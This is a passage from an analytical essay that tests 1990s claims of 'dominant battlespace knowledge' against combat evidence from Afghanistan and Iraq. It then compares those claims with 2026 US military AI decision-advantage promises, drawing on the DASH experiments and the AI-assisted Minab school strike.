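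Biddle's figure may even overstate the sensors' performance, because it leaves out any positions that nobody ever found. But he does not estimate how many positions the same troops would have found with older equipment, so the figure cannot measure how much the sensors helped.

The Americans won. *The Coils of the Anaconda*, a history of the operation, calls it "hardly a defeat" and reports comparatively light US casualties and heavy enemy ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Airpower of Anaconda* acknowledges that the troops "took a beating" at first but gives air power much of the credit for the eventual success. Biddle agrees that precision bombing was very lethal but found that it could not eliminate all resistance. After more than a week of heavy bombing, fighters on one hill still fired on the infantry who came to take it. The garrison of one command post was still resisting despite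 five bomb craters around the post.

Biddle's evidence is better than a single hard case because he compared many fights within one campaign. In October 2001 Afghan Taliban stood on ridge crests, where American special forces once spotted them from eight to ten kilometres away. Within days, some units were camouflaging their vehicles with mud. By December al Qaeda fighters were hiding in culverts and burned-out vehicles, and one counterattack came within 100 to 200 metres before anyone saw it. The enemy had become more skilful, while American sensors had not become worse. This was partly because foreign fighters had replaced Afghan conscripts and militiamen, and partly because the survivors had learned. Owens had claimed that his system would help US forces adapt faster than their opponents, but in this campaign the opponents adapted quickly enough to remove much of the US advantage in finding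 them.

McMaster took most of his account of Afghanistan from Biddle's work, and Biddle advised him on the paper, so their matching accounts of Anaconda count as one body of evidence.

### Iraq in 2003

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the best evidence in favour of dominant battlespace knowledge. American and British forces took Baghdad in three weeks with few losses. Mackubin Owens, a Naval War College professor who shares the admiral's surname, gave part of the credit to a "networked" force that could strike quickly on fresh intelligence. Owens (2004) explained in *A Review of The Iraq War* that aircraft could attack Iraqi units that massed, and ground troops could easily defeat those that dispersed. Iraqi commanders hoped a large sandstorm would hide their movements, but aircraft kept hitting their units through it.

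McMaster also praised the technology, including satellite navigation, which kept units moving through the sandstorms, and digital maps that showed commanders all their own forces and much of the enemy's. He wrote that technology "can greatly reduce" friction, a larger concession than Watts made. But he listed questions that no sensor could have answered before the invasion, including how hard the Iraqi army would fight and whether it would blow up the bridges over the Euphrates.

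Objective Peach was one of those bridges, about 30 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone captured it on 2 April with about 1,000 soldiers and some 30 tanks. Marcone later said that he had received almost no information about the Iraqis defending it. That evening he learned from an intercepted message that one Iraqi brigade was coming, but by his account three arrived during the night, with 25 to 30 tanks and at least 5,000 men. His troops held the bridge because they had heavy armour, good night sights and air support. This is one commander's estimate of a confused night battle, and the number of brigades is less certain than the fact that he was surprised. Marcone was at the most important point of the advance, and his army had complete control of the air, but he still could not find out what forces were approaching.

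Easy victories are also a selected sample. Watts praised American performance in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq but observed that the opponents were "not exactly first-rate". He thought the most troubling friction appeared after the major fighting ended, when the United States struggled to turn military success into a stable Iraq. Owens's system could do little about this, since it mainly produced targets, unit assignments and strike assessments.

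### The reply that nobody had built the system

In his *Military Power in the 21st Century* keynote address, given during the first months of the Afghan war, Owens blamed disappointing results on management and "legacy culture" rather than technology. He said that the United States led the world in battlespace knowledge but was "far from our potential capability". Each service still decided for itself what to buy, and the first-year budget for joint experiments, he said, was smaller than the military's budget for Viagra. He proposed creating a joint council to set requirements and merging the services' intelligence, communications, medical and logistics offices.

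Owens repeated the complaint at a conference in May 2002. Nextgov's *DOD focus on joint networks urged* (2002) reports that he thought joint networking was moving far too slowly while money went to a new howitzer and a new warship, and that defence agencies meant to connect the services had become "nine additional stovepipes". He was by then co-chief executive of the satellite company Teledesic, so he had a commercial interest in joint networking, but other evidence supports his complaint. The Black Hawk accident showed how badly two services could coordinate, and McMaster, his critic, also wanted a joint command network.

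The reply cannot be tested if every failure counts as proof that the network was incomplete. In 1995 Owens thought the United States could finish the work early in the next century if it hurried, but he never named a result that would prove him wrong. The reply also weakens his own case. If nobody had built the system, the victories of 1991 and 2003 are not evidence that it works, and it could hardly have "demonstrated the ability" to reduce friction by February 1996, as he claimed.

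A fairer test is whether connecting the services would have prevented a given failure. It probably would have prevented the Black Hawk accident, and it might have shown Schwarzkopf where his leading units were. By 2003 digital maps had largely solved the problem of locating friendly units, as Owens had expected. Objective Peach could count either way. If some sensor had seen the extra brigades and the report never reached Marcone, a better network would have helped him.

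Anaconda is much stronger evidence against Owens. Some al Qaeda fighters sat under overhanging rock, invisible even from close range, and a network cannot pass on what no sensor has detected. Biddle doubted that any surveillance technology likely to arrive soon could reliably find such positions from a distance. The same objection applies to Iraq's hidden nuclear sites. The record therefore supports Owens's claims about knowledge of friendly forces and of enemies in the open, but counts against his claims about enemies who hide well.

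### Future Combat Systems

Owens complained that the Pentagon would not pay for his revolution, but the US Army soon staked much of its future on a version of it. The army had been embarrassed in 1999, when it needed more than 500 transport flights to bring a helicopter task force to Albania and then never used it against the Serbs. It wanted a lighter force that it could deploy faster. The Future Combat Systems programme was meant to equip that force with new vehicles, drones, robots and ground sensors on a single network. Early plans called for vehicles of roughly 20 tons, compared with about 70 for the army's main tank. Information was supposed to make up for the lighter armour, because crews would "see first, understand first, act first" and destroy the enemy from beyond the range of its weapons.

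McMaster reports that the designers expressed this idea in a formula:

combat power = [(manoeuvre + firepower + protection) × leadership]^information

None of these quantities has a unit, so the formula is closer to a slogan than a calculation. Still, it shows how much the design depended on information. If the expression inside the square brackets equals 100, an information value of 1 gives a combat power of 100, but a value of 0.5 gives only 10.

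McMaster worried mainly that officers would design units that could fight only if the claims of dominant battlespace knowledge were true. He noted that official papers had changed "perfect" intelligence to "near-perfect" without changing the plans that relied on it. The army had already cut a quarter of the heavy close-combat formations from its divisions. It had supported the cut with computer exercises in which near-perfect intelligence let long-range weapons make up for the loss. The exercises should have tested whether such intelligence was achievable, but they assumed it. McMaster also cited a RAND study, which found that even if every emerging technology worked perfectly in 2020, it would be "difficult if not impossible" to detect ground forces that used cover and deception, dispersed, and mixed with civilians.

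His argument is also a problem for Owens's claim about relative knowledge, because a force may know far more than its enemy and still not know enough to survive in thin armour. Marcone's soldiers could survive being surprised at Objective Peach because they had tanks.

In April 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled the vehicle part of the programme, worth about $87 billion, and the army ended the whole programme later that year. Gates said the design relied on greater awareness to compensate for less armour and did not adequately reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. McMaster had criticised the same trade, but Gates also had doubts about the contract, and the programme had long struggled with cost and immature technology. No brigade ever took the complete system into battle, and it was a network for one service, not the network for all the services that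 Owens had wanted.

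## AI decision-advantage claims compared with the 1990s record

After Future Combat Systems was cancelled, the American military still hoped to win through information, and it now places that hope in AI. In the 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence department), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". Among other projects, he wants AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

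### What officials and forecasters promise

Hegseth mostly claims an advantage relative to the enemy. He writes that "speed wins", that the forces must update their software "faster than the enemy can adapt", and that they must maintain "overmatch" (clear superiority). He does not promise that anyone will see the whole battlefield. The U.S. Navy similarly expects "faster, better decisions" and intends to out-fight "any adversary", and the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* offers "decisive decision advantage over near-peer adversaries". The Air Force's claim goes beyond the record of 1991 and 2003, when the victories were over much weaker opponents.

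A Department of War press release comes closest to an absolute claim in its statement that AI systems "will guarantee decision superiority". The claim is absolute only in its certainty, because superiority is relative. Nobody can guarantee superiority, since it depends partly on how well the enemy decides.

Outside government, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a much larger claim about relative advantage in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that a one-to-three-year lead in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, the same war that had inspired Owens.

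| | Dominant battlespace knowledge | AI decision advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Know much more than the opponent | Decide and adapt faster than the opponent |
| Source of the technology | Largely civilian computing and communications | Largely commercial AI models |
| Why the lead should last | Opponents lack the linked system | Computing power, capital and two decades of operational data |
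| What software could do at the time | Match patterns and pass on data | Summarise documents, suggest targets and draft plans |
| State of the system | Never completed across the services | In use for targeting in a major air campaign |

Owens never explained how a lead built on civilian technology would last. Hegseth has a partial answer in the U.S. military's operational data, which he says no other military can replicate. But American forces gathered much of that data while fighting insurgents, and it may be less useful against a large modern navy. Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and an opponent may be able to use some of those models too.

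Another of his instructions calls for a budget review of exercises and experiments that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI, which could make the claims harder to test. To show what AI adds, a trial also needs some forces that fight without it, as the JTIDS project had.

### Hughes's warning

Zach Hughes, a US Air Force pilot with 1,100 combat hours in A-10 attack aircraft, drew the parallel with the 1990s six years before Hegseth's strategy. In *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, Hughes (2020) recalled that the "system of systems" had fallen short of its promise and that one commentator thought it had produced a "fog of systems" instead. He gave four reasons why AI would probably add to the fog of war.

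Hughes's first argument was that commanders ask more of people whenever equipment makes their work easier. As fighters became easier to fly, pilots had to manage radar, then missiles, then stealth and electronic attack. Bombers that once needed nearly a dozen crew now fly with two. This is a good argument about workload, but Hughes accepts that such changes make the force as a whole more powerful, so it is not an objection to the relative claim.

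Hughes also expected AI to misread human intentions. In a RAND wargame, when a player withdrew forces to calm a crisis, the machines were likely to treat the withdrawal as a chance to press an advantage. He attributed this to statistical pattern-matching without an understanding of other minds. He was describing the AI of 2020, and newer models may interpret a withdrawal quite differently. But commanders would still have to guess how both the enemy and its software would interpret their moves.

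The third reason was speed. Hypersonic missiles leave so little time to respond that a person who must approve each shot may accept the machine's recommendation by default. Hughes cited automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, and doubted that requiring human approval would be a real check.

The fourth was deception. Researchers had used a few strips of tape to make a driverless car misread a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, and paint to make software identify a toy-sized turtle as a rifle. Engineers may have fixed those faults, but Hughes argued more broadly that AI gives each side more systems to deceive and makes convincing falsehoods easier to produce.

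Hughes had almost no evidence from AI in combat. There is more now, and Watts's three sources of friction (human limits, dispersed information and nonlinearity) are useful for examining it.

### Human limits and the DASH trials

AI should help most with human limits such as fatigue and fear, which do not affect software. The US Air Force has tested this in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in which AI tools and military staff work on battle-management problems.

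In the second DASH experiment, in August 2025, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. According to the Department of War, the tools were about as accurate as the human staff. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* adds that the machines took less than ten seconds to make a recommendation and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need nearly 17 hours to read them all.

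In the third experiment, in September 2025, human staff and AI tools had to produce whole courses of action. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied the tools, and the staff came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Some problems were routine, such as rerouting aircraft after damage to their base, and others were unusual, such as protecting a disabled navy vessel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent.

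Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, listed several qualifications in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations best, and one had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the staff often forgot or misremembered the contents. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The published figures also compare the best tool with typical human performance, which favours the machines.

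Even so, the design was not unreasonable, because tired people often face unfamiliar problems in war. The result is good evidence that AI can ease limits on memory and attention. It is weaker evidence of an advantage in battle, because the Air Force scored the plans for validity, whereas the JTIDS project counted the aircraft each side lost. Organisers also had to add the effects of weather by hand.

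Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If all 13 steps took equally long, cutting the time for one of them by 90 per cent would shorten the whole process by about 7 per cent. The steps probably differ in length, and AI may speed up the others as well. DefenseScoop's *shadow operations center-nellis* reports that by May 2026 the Air Force and Space Force were combining several tools in one experiment.

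In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes prediction, by which they mean filling in missing information, easier. Good data and human judgment about what matters then become more valuable, and enemies have more reason to interfere with both. This argument offers a way to interpret the DASH trials, in which people supplied the clean data and the commander's aims. A tool could then propose 300 ways to protect a ship, but someone still had to decide how many aircraft the ship was worth.

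Emelia Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reach a compatible conclusion in *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025). Their paper is a policy analysis and does not include a trial. They think AI can help commanders, but warn against using a system outside the conditions it was built for, relying on unsuitable data, and trusting its output too readily.

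### Dispersed information and the Minab school strike

AI can combine scattered information only if someone has collected it and the system can reach it. The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest test so far. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior US officials said they relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, and uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

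Maven can reduce hours or days of wartime planning to minutes, but it did not bring a quick end to the fighting. US commanders were still launching strikes in July, though nobody can say how the campaign would have gone without AI.

On the first day, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime.

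No official finding has established what part AI played. The Pentagon's inquiry might do so, but it was still unpublished on 23 October and had no release date, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the public evidence therefore comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts differ.

In March, officials quoted in the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They said Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officers and others blamed human analysts. The site had probably been on a list of fixed targets the military had compiled over decades, whereas the AI was mostly for finding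 unknown or moving targets.

In October, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes' summary of their account, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven recommended it as a target, and some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site. Both the March and October accounts attribute the mistake to records that people had failed to correct, but neither establishes whether Maven made anyone less likely to check.

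Some of the missing information existed. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting database because the systems were not connected. Owens could fairly cite this in support of his network. But CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* say that senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that target intelligence was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relies on the same CNN reporting, says the alerts were built into the targeting platform.

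If these accounts are right, the software gave a useful warning and people overrode it in the kind of haste Watts had feared. One obsolete label was also enough to make a school look like a target.

Better software would not remove the organisational obstacles, because an AI system cannot use information that organisations withhold. Cohen's sources said that during the war the Pentagon and Central Command, which ran the campaign, restricted even basic planning details that the services had usually shared.

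### Enemies who hide

Libicki's other limits, intent and denial, also apply to AI. In Ukraine, small drones watch much of the front and quickly attack vehicles that move in the open, much as he expected. Hidden targets are harder to find, and Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". This is one developer's estimate for small drones, and better software may find some of the targets that his misses.

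Ukraine also achieved surprise on 1 June 2025, when it launched drones from trucks near air bases deep inside Russia and damaged or destroyed a number of bombers. Sensors could easily have detected the trucks, but nothing obvious distinguished them from other freight traffic. Libicki described the same problem with pickup trucks. The raid does not show whether a country with better AI would have noticed a clue in advance, such as an odd pattern of rentals or deliveries.

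Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, expects AI to also help the side that is hiding. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that AI could make deception much more effective, so better analysis need not make war more transparent. A force could, for instance, use AI to work out which decoys an opponent's software would mistake for real targets, which would be a faster version of the Serbs' methods in Kosovo.

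### Where the parallel breaks down

Much of the 1990s record concerns a gap between what sensors could detect and what staffs could interpret, which AI may now fill. A modern system can go far beyond Libicki's search for straight lines, comparing years of satellite images and reading documents that no analyst has time for. This might have helped at Minab, where Albergotti notes that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that even Iranian business listings included the school. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to miss this. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, which suggests that it drew a similar conclusion.

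This also weakens the argument Watts borrowed from Hayek. AI cannot retrieve knowledge that exists only in people's heads, but the Minab note and the business listings were already in writing, and AI is good at finding scattered written facts.

AI also improves much faster than military hardware. The companies in the second DASH experiment had two weeks to develop their software, and a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. An old model's mistakes are therefore poor evidence about its successors. For example, critics still quote Maven's accuracy scores from 2024, which are a poor guide to the accuracy of the version in use now.

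Rapid software updates could also help Owens's forces adapt faster than their enemies, as he claimed they would. In Afghanistan, monthly updates might have helped sensors detect Taliban vehicles camouflaged with mud, but not fighters sheltering under rock that no sensor could penetrate. Enemies can update their software too, and each new version may fail in ways that nobody has had time to discover.

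The relative claim can hold even if AI does not succeed everywhere, just as the JTIDS link did not have to give pilots a perfect picture. Most of Hughes's reasons apply to both sides in a war. If AI makes deception easier, the side with better AI can use it to mislead its opponent, and may gain an advantage even if its own view gets worse. Refuting the relative claim would require showing that the two sides suffer about equally, which neither Hughes nor Geist has done.

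Finally, AI might bring an advantage that has little to do with awareness. One of Hegseth's projects aims to turn intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons "in hours not years", and Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on AI speeding up research of every kind. Owens proposed to link weapons that mostly existed already, so the failures of his idea are weak evidence against an advantage from invention. The Gulf War also does little to support the case for such an advantage, because a country with better AI could not count on an enemy that fought as badly as Iraq.
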